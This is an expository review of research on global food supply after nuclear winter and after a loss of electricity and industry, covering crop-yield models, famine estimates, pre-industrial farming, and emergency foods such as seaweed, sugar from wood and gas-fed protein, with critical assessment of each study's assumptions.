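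The climate simulations are weakest on the ocean's slow response. Studies of that response depend on a single model, according to the National Academies committee. The ocean may stay cool for decades after the soot has gone, but most runs end after 15 to 20 years because they take so much computing time. Hardly any simulations cover the weather in year 25, which would matter a great deal to survivors trying to rebuild.

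### Harvests

Crop models simulate a plant's growth day by day from temperature, light, water and nutrients, and calculate whether it ripens and how much it yields. Jägermeyr and colleagues (2020) did the most thorough study at the small end of the range, running six crop models on the 5 Tg war. Averaged over five years, world production fell by 13 percent for maize, 11 percent for wheat, 3 percent for rice and 17 percent for soybeans. In the worst year, combined production of the four crops fell by about 12 percent, four times the largest drop on record. Cold did more damage than lost rain or light, so the greatest losses were in the United States, Europe and China, where they lasted 10 to 15 years.

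*Adapting agriculture to climate catastrophes* (Shi and colleagues, 2025) covered all six amounts of soot but only one crop, maize, which it simulated at 38,572 locations with a single crop model, Cycles. Annual production fell by 7 percent after the 5 Tg war and by 80 percent after the 150 Tg war, and took between 7 and 12 years to recover. Press accounts such as Mulhollem's *Simulating the unthinkable* give the soot in these same two scenarios in US tons, as 5.5 million and 165 million.

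For the same 5 Tg war, Jägermeyr's team estimated a maize loss of 13 percent and Shi's team estimated 7 percent. Part of the gap may come from how the teams averaged over years and chose planting dates. Jägermeyr's team gave a margin of only one percentage point either way, which does not capture all the uncertainty, since Shi's figure lies well outside it.

Crop models are less reliable for the larger wars because researchers build and tune them on fields under ordinary sun. Jehn points out that nobody has calibrated them for the dim light of a nuclear winter, and researchers are only now growing plants in chambers to see how they respond. A simple model might overstate the loss, since leaves use weak light more efficiently than strong light. It might also understate the loss, since plants that are both cold and short of light might fail in ways that no model includes. This uncertainty matters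 a good deal at 150 Tg but hardly at all at 5 Tg, when the sky is only slightly dimmer. Even at 150 Tg, it may not change the broad result in the north, because a plant that freezes in July yields nothing however much light it gets.

Shi's team also simulated farmers switching to faster-ripening types of maize when the weather cooled, then switching back as it warmed. Over the whole recovery, this raised production by 10 percent compared with planting the same types throughout. The increase would help, but harvests would still be very small. If a farm that used to produce 100 tonnes is down to 20, another 10 percent brings it to 22. Farmers would also need suitable seed nearby before planting, and Shi's team expects seed to run short. They propose stocking regional kits of seed and farming advice in advance. Moving different crops into new regions might raise production more than changing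 the type of maize.

Many farmers in poorer countries don't buy commercial seed but save seed from landraces, traditional varieties that generations of farmers have adapted to local conditions. McLaughlin and colleagues studied 6,384 samples of these varieties: 3,404 of maize, 1,779 of sorghum, 986 of rice and 215 of barley. They used the Cycles model to simulate growth in the place each sample came from. In the second year after a 150 Tg war, the crop failed to ripen at 90 percent of the barley sites, 54 percent of the maize sites and 33 percent of the sorghum sites. For the two main kinds of rice, the figures were 62 and 51 percent. Where tropical crops did ripen, they could take twice as long as usual. The model used one set of growth traits for each species, so the results describe a typical plant at each site, and a hardy local variety might do better.

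The team then asked whether farmers could use a better-suited variety from elsewhere. They matched the genes of each landrace to the climate it came from. Then, for the most vulnerable sites where a crop could still ripen, they searched for the variety whose genes best suited the new, colder climate. The best match was usually in another country, between 1,000 and 10,000 kilometers away. It tended to come from a colder, higher place than the site that needed it, such as a mountain valley. The best match within the same country was always worse, though the gap was smaller in countries with a wide range of climates. For many sites, even the best variety in the world was a poor fit.

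The researchers checked the matching against trials in which Mexican scientists had grown thousands of maize landraces in 13 test gardens. Varieties that the method rated as well suited performed better, and the link was too consistent to be chance, but it was very weak. The rating explained at most about 3 percent of the differences between plants in the two traits that the researchers plotted. The study supports a general warning that local seed would stop suiting local weather, but it gives a government little basis for deciding which variety to ship to which district.

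These losses come from the climate alone. According to Jehn, shortages of fertilizer and pesticide would cut yields further.

### Ultraviolet light

A nuclear war would also damage the ozone layer, which absorbs most of the sun's ultraviolet light. Fireballs produce nitrogen oxides that destroy ozone, and soot speeds up the loss by heating the stratosphere. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (Xu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compares two sets of simulations of the 5 Tg war. In the older set, the world loses about 25 percent of its ozone, and UV-B, the most harmful ultraviolet light that reaches the ground in quantity, increases by roughly 20 percent at its peak. The newer set includes chlorine and bromine from burning cities and more realistic chemistry. In it, the ozone loss is about 40 percent and the peak increase in UV-B is as much as 55 percent.

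After a war that puts 150 Tg of soot into the atmosphere, the world loses up to 75 percent of its ozone, but the soot blocks ultraviolet along with the rest of the sunlight, so UV-B at the surface first falls by about 90 percent. It rises above normal only as the soot clears, and is about 40 percent above normal in the eighth and ninth years. The ultraviolet index in the tropics then passes 35, and the World Health Organization classes anything above 11 as extreme.

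Skin cancer would be a small part of the harm. Xu and colleagues estimate up to 75,000 extra deaths over a century from the 5 Tg war, about as many as skin cancer now causes in a year. For the 150 Tg war they find a slight decrease, because the early years would be dark. Their calculation uses the population of 2000, doesn't account for deaths from the war or the famine, and assumes that people would spend as much time outdoors as before, though survivors who farmed by hand would probably spend more. In the worst years, light-skinned people could stay in the sun unprotected for only about ten minutes in much of Europe, North America and China.

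Shi and colleagues find that ultraviolet damage peaks six to eight years after the war and can cut annual maize production by a further 7 percent. Mulhollem adds this to the 80 percent loss from cold to get a worst case of 87 percent. That addition looks wrong for any single year, because the cold is worst in the second and third years, when soot still shields the ground from ultraviolet, and the harvest has begun to recover by the time the ultraviolet peaks. Ultraviolet light would slow that recovery when people had already used up their food stores.

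### How many people the remaining food could support

Lili Xia, a climate scientist at Rutgers University, and colleagues published the best-known estimate for the whole chain in Nature Food in August 2022. They covered cases from 5 to 150 Tg of soot, and counted livestock and fish as well as crops. In the most severe case, world crop production fell by almost 90 percent. They also estimated how many people in each country would not have enough food two years after the war. The total ranges from 260 million to 5.3 billion, depending on the amount of soot.

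Livestock and fish do little to change these totals. Animals return only a small part of the calories they eat, so a herd mainly competes with people for grain, and slaughtering it provides meat only once. Fish supply about 1 percent of the calories people eat, so even an unharmed ocean could not replace the grain. After a large war, the light available to marine plants could fall by half.

Xia's team expressed the size of a food gap as a number of people, under assumptions that stay fixed whatever happens. If the farms and fisheries of a country of 100 million people can still provide half of what everyone needs, the method counts 50 million people as having enough and 50 million as having none. Many writers quote the results as deaths, though the team calculated something narrower. The 2025 review *Extinction of the human species*, for example, reports that over 2 billion people could die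 after a war between India and Pakistan and over 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia. Scientific American's *Nuclear War Could Spark Global Famine* describes the larger figure as the number of people on the brink of death in a worst case.

Several of those assumptions make the number too high to use as a forecast. Under them, no food crosses a border, farmers do not switch crops or regions, nobody produces food by new methods, and people eat only part of the grain that now goes to animals and fuel. Jehn contrasts this with later modeling in which trade continues, people adapt quickly, and countries might prevent many or even all of the famine deaths.

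One assumption instead lowers the estimated death toll. The method gives full rations to the people it counts as fed, so no food goes to people who later starve. In a real famine people would share, hoard and steal, and those who eventually died would have eaten for months. If the 100 million people in the example split their food equally, all of them would be on half rations, and far more than 50 million might die. The method also leaves out the disease, violence and breakdown of government that usually accompany famine. So 5.3 billion is neither an upper nor a lower limit on deaths, even if every earlier step in the chain is correct.

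Farms normally grow nearly 6,000 kcal of crops per person per day. By rough arithmetic, a loss of 12 percent, as in the worst year of the 5 Tg war, would leave more than 5,200 kcal, about two and a half times the 2,100 that a person needs. The world as a whole would still have enough calories, but people would go hungry because grain was fed to animals, made into fuel, or kept in the countries that grew it. Almost all of the 0.26 billion people who go hungry in Xia's mildest case would therefore do so because of choices that governments and traders could make differently.

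After a 90 percent loss, farms would produce about 600 kcal per person per day. Even if people ate all of it, fed none to animals and distributed it perfectly worldwide, it would support fewer than three people in ten. Once stored food ran out, most survivors of the war would need food from crops planted in different places or from sources other than ordinary farming.

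## Models of farming and food supply without electricity, fuel and industry

A long power failure first cuts people off from existing food, and months later it shrinks the next harvest. Researchers have modeled these two effects separately, and very few have studied a long power failure that coincides with a nuclear winter.

### How a power failure reaches the food supply

Systems that need continuous electricity and have no reserve would stop first. Card payments, shop tills and filling station pumps fail at once, even if the tanks below the pumps are full. Tap water lasts until the elevated tanks drain, often within a day. Food stays safe for about four hours in a closed refrigerator and about two days in a full freezer. Warehouses and phone companies have generators, but most keep only a few days of fuel, and the trucks that deliver more also need fuel. Within a week or two, most dairies,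 slaughterhouses and flour mills have shut or are burning the last of their diesel, and city shops have little left to sell.

Denkenberger and colleagues divide the links behind such failures into tight ones, which break within 24 hours, and loose ones, which take days or months. In their example, a severe pandemic keeps power workers at home. Small blackouts go unrepaired until the grid becomes unbalanced and power stations shut down automatically, with too few staff left to restart them. Phones, water supply and oil and gas production then fail, and without them nobody can deliver spare parts to the grid. Panic buying would speed this up. *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse*, which covers solar flares among other rare disasters, reports a forecast that people would rush to buy petrol, bottled water and food that keeps. It also notes that businesses now hold small inventories and depend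 on long supply chains.

In *Assessing the Impact of Catastrophic Electricity Loss on the Food Supply Chain*, Blouin, Herwix and colleagues (2024) made a first attempt to calculate how food supply worsens as an outage goes on. Their model connects the electric grid, liquid fuels, the internet, transport and the workforce, so that a shortage in one can slow the others. They checked it against the Venezuelan blackouts of 2019 and then applied it to the United States. If a cyberattack badly damaged the grid and engineers restored it within weeks or months, Americans would eat much less, but there would probably still be enough calories for everyone if people shared them evenly. If an electromagnetic pulse cut power to most of the continental United States and recovery took a year, there could be a famine.

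Hardship therefore seems to become famine after somewhere between a few months and a year, about as long as the world's grain stocks would last. The result for a full year is much less certain, because Venezuela's blackouts lasted days at a time and can't be used to check the model's predictions for the tenth month. The United States is also an unusually favorable case, since most of its crops normally go to animals and fuel.

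A solar storm now looks less likely to cause an outage this wide. Denkenberger and colleagues wrote in 2021 that a storm like that of 1859, which damaged telegraph lines, could disable perhaps a tenth of the world's electricity and industry. In *Global transformer overheating from geomagnetic storms*, Rivers, Gajewski and Denkenberger (2024) modeled how much the currents from a storm would overheat high-voltage transformers. They found that a storm with a 1 in 10,000 yearly probability would leave about 1 percent of people in Europe and North America without power for months or years. Denkenberger raises money to prepare for such outages, so a low estimate runs against his interest and deserves some weight.

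### Yields without industrial inputs

The outage would affect farming by the next planting season. *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2023) estimates how far yields would fall for maize, rice, soybeans and wheat, which provide 57 percent of the calories in the human diet. The team used maps that divide the world into squares about 9 kilometers across at the equator and give each crop's yield around 2010, the nitrogen applied as fertilizer and manure, the amount of pesticide, and the share of cropland under irrigation. They had no world map of farm machinery, so they inferred its use from how farmers tilled the soil, since deep plowing usually takes a tractor. They also included temperature, moisture and soil so that they would not attribute the effects of a good climate to fertilizer.

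For each crop they then fitted an equation of this form:

ln(expected yield) = b₀ + b₁ × nitrogen + b₂ × pesticides + b₃ × irrigation + b₄ × machinery + terms for climate and soil

Because the left side of each equation is a logarithm, the effects of the inputs on yield multiply. If losing irrigation left 60 percent of a crop and losing machinery left 70 percent, losing both would leave 42 percent. The team fitted the equations to four-fifths of the squares and tested them on the rest. The fit was good by the usual standard for such models, best for maize and worst for soybeans.

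The input that affected yields most differed by crop. Maize yields fell by 40 percent when irrigation went from its heaviest use to none. The same change cut soybean yields by 36 percent for machinery, and wheat yields by 45 percent for nitrogen fertilizer and 39 percent for pesticides. Soybeans hardly responded to nitrogen fertilizer because they take nitrogen from the air. The results for rice are less reliable. The paper gives the effect of nitrogen on rice as 45 percent in one sentence and 18 percent in another, and in its fitted equation rice yields rise by more than 10 percent when farmers stop using pesticides. The team suspects poor data, in which case the true loss of rice would be larger than predicted.

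To predict the effects of a catastrophe, they lowered the inputs in two phases. In the first year, irrigation that relies on powered pumps stops. They assumed that farmers still have the nitrogen fertilizer left over from a normal year's production, about 12 percent of what they usually use, and a similar share of pesticides. The diesel already above ground would run the world's farm machines for a little over a year. People slaughter most livestock and keep only working cattle, one for every 5 hectares, whose manure supplies about 8 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare. From the second year, farmers have that manure and whatever water flows without pumps, but no fuel, manufactured fertilizer or pesticides.

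| Crop | Yield loss in the first year | Yield loss after stocks run out |
|---|---|---|
| Maize | 30% | 48% |
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |
| Rice | 32% | 35% |
| Soybeans | 15% | 42% |

The 37 percent wheat loss in the review by García Martínez and colleagues is for the first year, when farmers still have some industrial inputs, although the review gives it as the loss for farming with none.

Crop yields fall most in North America and Oceania, by about 30 percent in the first year and almost 48 percent afterward. In Europe and South America, the loss is about 25 percent in the first year and 44 percent afterward, and in parts of Central Europe it reaches 75 percent. Asia loses about 32 percent on average over the two phases and Africa about 26 percent, with little difference between the phases. Farmers in the hardest-hit regions get high yields by using a lot of fertilizer, pesticide and machinery,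 so their yields fall further without them. A farmer who already plants by hand and buys no fertilizer would harvest about as much as before. The hardest-hit regions include the main exporters, so countries whose own harvests barely fell could still lose their imports.

The broad pattern is convincing, but the estimates are weakest for poor regions, where farms most resemble those in a world without industry. The equations overestimate yields where yields are already very low, and the team counted any predicted increase as no change, so part of Africa's apparent resilience may come from the method. The team also excluded squares with under 100 hectares of a crop, which removed between 44 and 72 percent of the data points but at most 3.2 percent of production. Many squares in Africa were excluded because they lacked data on machinery and pesticides.

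Moersdorf and colleagues think they underestimated the loss, mainly because they had no data on seed. Most maize farmers plant hybrid seed, which they buy every year because saved seed performs poorly, and there may not be enough traditional seed to replace it. But the missing data could also have raised the model's estimate of the loss. Farmers who buy hybrid seed tend to buy fertilizer too, so the equations may attribute part of the seed's benefit to fertilizer.

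A larger problem is that the scenario assumes a lot still works. The first-year figures assume that somebody shares the leftover fertilizer evenly among the world's farms and that farmers get nearly all the diesel. The scenario leaves gasoline for essential transport, but heavy trucks, trains and ships mostly run on diesel. For the later years, it assumes farmers have plows, harnesses and hand tools that factories can no longer make. If these assumptions fail, the losses of the second phase could arrive in the first year, or the second phase could be worse than the table shows.

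### Could pre-industrial farming feed everyone?

In *Feeding everyone if industry is disabled* (2016), Cole, Denkenberger and colleagues expected yields to fall to pre-industrial levels, about 60 percent below today's, but concluded that farming strategies without industry could still feed everyone on Earth several times over. Denkenberger and colleagues later put the pre-industrial yield at about 1.3 dry tonnes per hectare a year and repeated that it could feed everyone.

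The world has about 1.5 billion hectares of cropland, which would produce 1.95 billion dry tonnes at 1.3 tonnes per hectare. A kilogram of dry grain contains about 4,000 kcal, so the harvest would provide roughly 2,600 kcal a day for each of 8.3 billion people. Farmers would have to keep perhaps a tenth as seed, leaving about 2,300 kcal. If another 13 percent were lost before reaching anyone, as happens now, people would get about 2,000 kcal each, slightly less than the standard 2,100.

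Pre-industrial yields on today's cropland could come close to feeding everyone, but would leave no surplus. This estimate assumes that farmers plant food on every hectare, including those that now grow cotton, coffee or hay, leave none fallow, and feed working animals only grass and straw. If the animals ate a quarter of the grain, people would get only about 1,500 kcal a day, far too little for farming by hand. Cole's "several times over" must therefore depend on more land or better yields. Losses are smaller in Moersdorf's model. Farms now grow nearly 6,000 kcal of crops per person a day, and a 45 percent cut would leave about 3,300 kcal before subtracting seed and spoilage.

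Getting the food to people would be harder than growing it. More than half of the world's people live in towns and cities, and a city of 10 million needs about 6,000 tonnes of grain a day, or about 240 large truckloads. At the yields just described, feeding the city would take 1.9 million hectares. If crops covered a third of the surrounding country and farm families ate half of what they grew, the fields would extend about 190 kilometers from the center. An ox cart might carry a tonne and cover 25 kilometers a day. The average round trip would take ten days, so 60,000 carts would be needed on the road at any time, and the oxen would also need food along the way. A city on a navigable river or a coast would be easier to supply, because boats can move grain without engines. The residents of an inland city in a dry region would probably have to leave.

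### Proposed measures and what people have tested

Most proposals for keeping up yields are old farming practices. One is to grow peas, beans and other legumes, which add nitrogen to the soil. Denkenberger and colleagues also suggest burning wood from landfills and spreading the ash. Ash supplies potassium and some phosphorus, but the nitrogen escapes in the smoke, so farmers would need legumes as well. Potatoes, yams and sweet potatoes yield more calories per hectare than most grains, but they are heavy to haul and do not keep as long. To clear forest without chainsaws, people could cut a ring of bark from each tree, wait for it to die and dry, and burn it where it stands. These methods work on farms that use them now, but it is uncertain whether people who have never used them could learn in time, and whether there would be enough legume seed.

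Animals could replace some of the tractors. At one animal for every 5 hectares, the world's cropland would need about 300 million, and there were 1.44 billion cattle in 2014. But modern cattle have been bred for meat and milk, hardly any in rich countries have been trained to pull, and training takes time. Farmers would also have to stop hungry people from eating the animals during the first winter. In Moersdorf's scenario, the remaining diesel would give farmers a year to train cattle and build plows and wagons, which may be the best use of it.

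Wood can also fuel engines. A gasifier heats wood with too little air to burn it fully, producing a gas, mostly nitrogen, carbon monoxide and hydrogen, that can run an ordinary gasoline engine. Hundreds of thousands of vehicles in Europe ran this way during the Second World War. In 2025, ALLFED published a study of using modified cars as small generators for critical services. It also published a method for turning a household oven into a wood-burning stove that heats a room. The engine has to survive the catastrophe, though, and an electromagnetic pulse might ruin a modern car's electronics.

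Governments could move people to farmland instead of bringing food to cities. A person eats about 220 kilograms of grain a year, more than three times an adult's typical weight, so moving someone once takes less transport than supplying them for a year. They could also help with planting and harvest. Denkenberger and colleagues propose that governments work out beforehand where people would go, starting with shelter and water, and negotiate with the places that would receive them. Horses or cattle could pull cars as wagons. The political problem looks much harder than the transport, because villages would have to accept large numbers of strangers just as food ran short.

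None of this can happen on a large scale unless people know what to do. Denkenberger and colleagues propose ten shortwave radio stations, which can transmit across oceans without cables or satellites, and 4,000 receivers with backup power, each of which could print instructions when connected to a laptop and printer. The equipment should survive an electromagnetic pulse if it is kept unplugged. The group estimates that the network would cost 5 million dollars and put 80 percent of the world's people within about 40 kilometers, or a day's walk, of a receiver. Protecting only the US grid against solar storms and pulses would cost about 20 billion dollars. Amateur radio operators might already provide a partial network, since perhaps 1.5 million of them can use shortwave. The first message would tell people that a plan exists and that they should not panic, so it would be useful only if a plan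 had been made.

*Non-food needs if industry is disabled* (Abdelkhaliq, Denkenberger and colleagues, 2016) concluded that nearly everyone's needs for water, sanitation, shelter, health care and transport could be met for the short and medium term. Households could fill bathtubs while the taps still had pressure, treat the water with bleach for a time, and later boil it or heat it in the sun. These estimates were made on paper, like most of the work on such measures. Denkenberger and colleagues wrote in 2021 that many of the measures were "theoretical only", and called for tests in which untrained people follow the instructions. A useful trial would have a district pump water, plant, haul grain and pass messages through a whole season without grid power or diesel. The closest thing to evidence on that scale comes from Cuba and North Korea, which lost much of their fuel and fertilizer after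 1991.

### When sunlight and industry fail together

Blouin, Jehn and Denkenberger (2024), in *Global Industrial Disruption Following Nuclear War*, estimated how much industry a nuclear war would disable. They used historical data and fire models to calculate the area each warhead would destroy, then compared it with a map of industrial sites. To estimate how far production would fall when factories lost their suppliers, they fitted a curve to seven past disruptions. In a war in which India and Pakistan each hit the other's cities with 85 small warheads, industrial output would fall by about 5 percent in India and 22 percent in Pakistan. In a war between the United States and Russia, with 2,030 warheads of 100 to 800 kilotons striking the United States, it would fall by about 58 percent in each country and by at least 20 percent worldwide.

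The team calculated the damage only for the United States and assumed that Russia would suffer in proportion. Seven past disruptions, all far smaller than a nuclear war, are thin evidence for the curve, which strongly affects the result. According to ALLFED's 2025 summary of the work, the explosions could destroy 3 percent of the world's industrial infrastructure, while output could fall by 25 percent, so almost all of the loss comes from broken supply chains. The estimate also leaves out financial panic, attacks on other NATO countries and electromagnetic pulses, which would all increase the loss.

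Even so, a fall of 20 or 25 percent is far from a total loss of industry. According to Moersdorf and colleagues, a pulse mainly affects the warring countries and their neighbors. Factories in Brazil, Australia or Indonesia might keep running, at least until they needed parts from the north. The most likely result of a US–Russian war may be that some countries lose both sunlight and industry, while others have a cold climate and a damaged but working economy. The second group could still make foods that depend on factories, and might send some to the first.

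Multiplying the separate estimates gives a rough idea of the worst case. In the year of lowest harvests after a 5 Tg war, a worldwide loss of farm inputs might cut the remaining harvest by 45 percent, to about 2,900 kcal per person per day before subtracting seed and spoilage. That could still feed everyone if people could transport it. After a 150 Tg war, the remaining 600 kcal would shrink to about 330. The actual combined loss may be smaller, because crops stunted by cold benefit less from fertilizer, or larger, because farmers without tractors or fuel would struggle to switch to new crops and fields.

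*Cropland expansion in a nuclear winter with loss of industry* (Monteiro, Hinge and colleagues, 2025) models this worst case. It assumes 150 Tg of soot, a collapse of industry everywhere, no fertilizer, and farmers growing winter wheat with draft animals. The animals could work over 700 million hectares of existing cropland and 120 million hectares of new land, mostly in the tropics. Farmers would harvest 8.3 billion tonnes of wheat over seven years, and the animals would eat a quarter of it. Production would eventually reach 80 percent of the calories humanity needs. But after feeding the animals, and with no trade to carry surpluses abroad, farms would meet only 30 percent of the need, leaving many countries, though not all, unable to feed themselves.

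An earlier abstract of *Cropland expansion in a nuclear winter with loss of industry* estimated that the wheat could feed more than half of the world's population by the fourth year. The newer version, which allocates animals country by country and does not let grain cross borders, gives a lower figure. Even that may be too high. A harvest of 8.3 billion tonnes over seven years from some 820 million hectares is about 1.4 tonnes per hectare a year, roughly what pre-industrial farmers got in normal sunlight. That average is possible if good harvests in later years offset poor ones in the coldest years, and if the cooled tropics suit wheat well, but it leaves little allowance for untrained oxen, missing plows and seed that has to come from another continent.

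Severe cold would also damage the water supply. *Frost depth increase under a nuclear winter scenario* (Lamilla Cuellar, Palm and colleagues, 2025) combined climate simulations of a US–Russian war with estimates of where cities have underground pipes, inferred from night-time lights and paved surfaces. It found that 5 to 9 million kilometers of pipe in 92 countries could freeze, and that these pipes are the main source of water for over 2 billion people. *Protection of subterranean water infrastructure in an abrupt sunlight reduction scenario* (Williams, Feng and colleagues, 2025) calculated that frost could reach more than 30 meters deep in the worst places. Piling soil over the pipes would take 113 to 141 days in several of its scenarios and would still leave 161 million people with damaged supplies. Factories could not make enough electric heating cable to protect even 1 percent of the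 pipes at risk.

Moving that much soil in four or five months presumably takes excavators and diesel, so the remedy suits a country that still has working industry after losing its sunlight. If the power had failed too, the pumps would stop long before the frost reached the pipes, and people would already be fetching water from wells and rivers. Water standing in the pipes would freeze sooner than flowing water and could burst them unless someone had drained them. Engineers who restored the electricity years later might then have to replace the network before the city could function again.

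Very few studies cover food production when the climate is disrupted and industry is lost at the same time. *Environmental Consequences of Nuclear War Volume II*, from 1985, examined the effects of climate and of lost farm inputs in turn, and concluded that together they could leave little or no agriculture across as much as a hemisphere. In 2017, Denkenberger and several co-authors published a paper on food without sun or industry, and Monteiro's team has produced the only recent model of global cropland under both losses. ALLFED researchers have taken part in nearly all the modeling of lost industry since 2016, including Moersdorf's. In 2025, ALLFED lost much of the funding from its main source and halved its budget.

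## Trials, pilot plants and engineering estimates of emergency foods

Most of the foods that researchers propose for a nuclear winter are already on the market. Farmers high in the Andes grow potatoes, Indonesian families farm seaweed from small boats, and a few factories make animal feed from bacteria grown on natural gas. But nobody has produced these foods under a darkened sky, or expanded production of any of them a hundredfold in a year or two during a famine. García Martínez and colleagues class relocated crops, greenhouses and seaweed as "mature, proven methods", which they are in normal weather. The evidence on how they would perform in a nuclear winter consists almost entirely of calculations.

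How soon emergency foods become available matters as much as how much they can supply. In *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios*, Pham, García Martínez and colleagues (2022) expect the world's food stocks to be nearly gone three to six months after a war that puts 150 Tg of soot into the atmosphere. They estimate that seaweed and sugar from wood could start to contribute after about six months, greenhouses after six months to a year, and gas-fed bacteria after about a year. These timelines assume that governments react quickly and that trade and industry keep working.

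### Cold-tolerant crops and greenhouses

After a large nuclear war, many tropical fields would be too cold for maize and rice but still warm enough for wheat, barley, potatoes, rapeseed or sugar beet. Relocating these crops toward the equator would use existing fields and tools, so it is probably the cheapest of the measures. ALLFED reports that Blouin, Rivers and colleagues simulated this in 2025 with a crop model called MINK and found that it could roughly double world food production in the worst years of a severe nuclear winter. If a 90 percent loss cut farm output to 600 kcal per person per day, doubling it would give 1,200 kcal, a little under three-fifths of what people need.

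The simulation presumably matches crops to a climate already specified in the model, whereas farmers would have to choose seed before they had seen a cold season. The seed supply would also limit how fast the new crops could spread. Farmers plant about 2 tonnes of potatoes per hectare and harvest around 20 in a normal year, so the planted area could grow at most tenfold per season even if people ate none of the crop. Rapeseed yields several hundred times the seed sown, but people have to press it for oil.

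Researchers at Pennsylvania State University and ALLFED have been growing crops in chambers that reproduce the cold and dim light of a nuclear winter, but the trials were unfinished in early 2026. The results could show whether potatoes form tubers and wheat fills its grain in weak light, which would directly test the estimate that relocation could double production. Field trials would still be needed because a chamber can't reproduce late frosts, pests, poor soil or a farmer's first attempt at an unfamiliar crop. Shaded plots on cold mountain farms might be an inexpensive way to start.

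A simple greenhouse is a timber frame covered with clear plastic film. It keeps off frost and holds some of the day's heat, so farmers could use it to grow maize, rice and soybeans in places that had become slightly too cold for these crops. It cannot make up for lost sunlight, and the film blocks a little more. Most of the cost is the initial film, timber and labor, because growers can ventilate the greenhouse by opening it.

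Other designs would need much more energy. Richards (2025), in *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture*, calculates that feeding the United States from greenhouses with filtered air would take about 125 percent of the country's electricity. The filters would keep out crop diseases, which aren't the problem in a nuclear winter. Growing all the food under lamps would take about seven times the country's electricity, which rules it out in any catastrophe. Growers in many countries already produce vegetables under plastic, but growing staple crops under plastic in dim light has been studied only through calculations.

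### Seaweed

Seaweed farmers attach living pieces to floating lines or frames, let them grow, and harvest most of the crop, keeping some to replant. Many species need little light, and the sea cools more slowly than the land. According to the Louisiana State University news release *Seaweed may be the key to feeding the world during nuclear winter*, researchers combined a growth model of the red seaweed *Gracilaria tikvahiae* with climate data for a nuclear winter and found that the seaweed would thrive in conditions that would ruin farms and fisheries. Hale's *Hope You Like Seaweed, Because We'll All Be Eating It* (2024) reports that the team, led by Florian Jehn, estimated that within 9 to 14 months seaweed could supply the equivalent of 45 percent of the world's food demand, divided among food, animal feed and biofuel.

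Hinge, Grilo and colleagues (2025), in *Seaweed cultivation*, describe Jehn's simulation as the only published estimate of seaweed growth after such a loss of sunlight. They took their growth rates from it, so an error in the simulation would affect both studies. In their calculation, farmers start with 12 tonnes of wet seaweed per hectare and harvest when it reaches 36. If it grows by about 5 percent a day, a cycle takes 96 days and a hectare yields 10 dry tonnes a year. At 15 percent a day, a cycle takes 29 days and the yield is 33 tonnes. At the faster rate, farmers who replanted the whole crop could multiply their stock more than a thousandfold in seven months. A shortage of rope, floats, boats or trained workers would therefore probably slow the expansion more than a shortage of seaweed.

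Hinge and colleagues considered only water up to 100 meters deep and within 46 kilometers of a port. They found that farmers could grow about 250 million dry tonnes of seaweed a year for no more than $500 a tonne, and about 750 million tonnes for no more than $1,000. That works out to about 9 percent of the calories the world's people need at the lower cost limit, and about 26 percent at the higher one. In the cheapest places, the cost is $400 to $450 a tonne, so 2,100 kcal of dried seaweed would cost a little over 40 cents before transport and further processing.

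Nearly all the suitable water is in the tropics. Indonesia, Nigeria and India could grow the most, and the lowest-cost producers would work by hand. A hectare farmed by hand takes about 2,500 hours of labor a year, compared with 65 hours on a mechanized farm, but the initial investment is about $4,000 instead of $124,000. Growing the whole 750 million tonnes by hand would take around 60 million full-time workers. The total investment would be $569 billion, and Madagascar's share would exceed its annual GDP. Poor tropical countries would therefore need loans or buyers abroad during a global crisis.

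Drying is the weakest step in seaweed production. Fresh seaweed is almost 90% water, and in most of the high-yield areas the air would be too damp to dry it all year round. Industrial drying takes about 10 kilowatt-hours per dry kilogram, nearly four times the food energy in the product. Hinge and colleagues attribute about half the total cost to drying. Coastal towns could avoid much of the drying by eating seaweed fresh, but people far inland could not.

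Iodine limits how much seaweed people can eat. The diets that Pham and colleagues propose include at most 175 kcal of seaweed a day and still contain too much iodine in the later months, though boiling removes a good part of it. If everyone ate that amount, they would use about 240 million dry tonnes a year, close to what Hinge and colleagues expect farmers to grow for under $500 a tonne. Most seaweed grown beyond that would have to go to animals or fuel, which would return far fewer calories.

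### Sugar from wood

Wood consists mainly of cellulose and hemicellulose, which are long chains of sugar molecules, and lignin, which binds them together. People cannot digest wood, but a factory can break it up, remove the lignin and use an enzyme, cellulase, to split the chains into sugars that people can eat. The process turns 36 to 50 percent of the wood's dry weight into sugar.

Some American plants already make food-grade sugar this way, and others make it as a step in producing ethanol from plant fiber. If the fiber-ethanol plants stopped at the sugar, they would supply only about 1.5 percent of the country's calories. Making more would require converting other factories. Richards estimates that the country's corn-ethanol plants, paper mills and breweries could together make about 32 million tonnes of sugar a year, most of it in the corn-ethanol plants. This would take about 40 percent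 of the wood that Americans now harvest.

Richards equates this output with 52 percent of US calorie needs, which seems to assume 4,000 kcal per kilogram. Part of the sugar from wood is xylose, which people use less efficiently, and an ALLFED estimate cited in the study puts the mixture at about 3,300 kcal per kilogram. At that value, 32 million tonnes would supply about 42 percent of US needs. The plants would also need more than twice the estimated US output of cellulase, which Richards had to infer from market prices. Acid can replace the enzyme, but supplying all the country's calories that way would take more than three times the country's sulfuric acid supply.

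ALLFED's figures for converting each kind of factory imply a total cost of about $23 billion. A separate model of a single paper mill implies a total of $63 billion. Even the higher figure is small compared with the cost of replacing farms with gas-fed protein, and conversion would be faster than building new plants. But nobody has tried converting a brewery or paper mill in an emergency, so both the cost and the six-month starting time are engineering estimates.

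### Protein from natural gas

Some bacteria live on methane, the main component of natural gas. Factories grow them in steel tanks of water with dissolved minerals and a source of nitrogen, and pump in methane and oxygen. Centrifuges separate the cells from the water, and dryers turn them into a powder that is about 70 percent protein. Companies such as Unibio and Calysta make the powder as feed for fish and livestock.

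Before people could eat the cells, an extra heat treatment would be needed, which can reduce their nucleic acids (DNA and RNA) to a safe level. Nucleic acids make up about 7 percent of the cells. The human body turns them into uric acid, and too much uric acid causes gout and kidney stones. The makers of Quorn, a meat substitute made from a fungus fed on sugar, have dealt with the same problem for decades.

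Individual plants of the necessary size have existed, but they used other raw materials. A British factory could make up to 75,000 tonnes a year from methanol, and some Soviet plants made about 100,000 tonnes from petroleum wax. The largest proposed natural-gas plants would also make about 100,000 tonnes. Methanol would be a poor choice for an American emergency because the country would have to produce about 20 times as much as it does now. Singapore has approved the sale of another company's protein as human food. This protein comes from bacteria fed on hydrogen and carbon dioxide, but feeding the United States that way would take three times the country's current hydrogen output.

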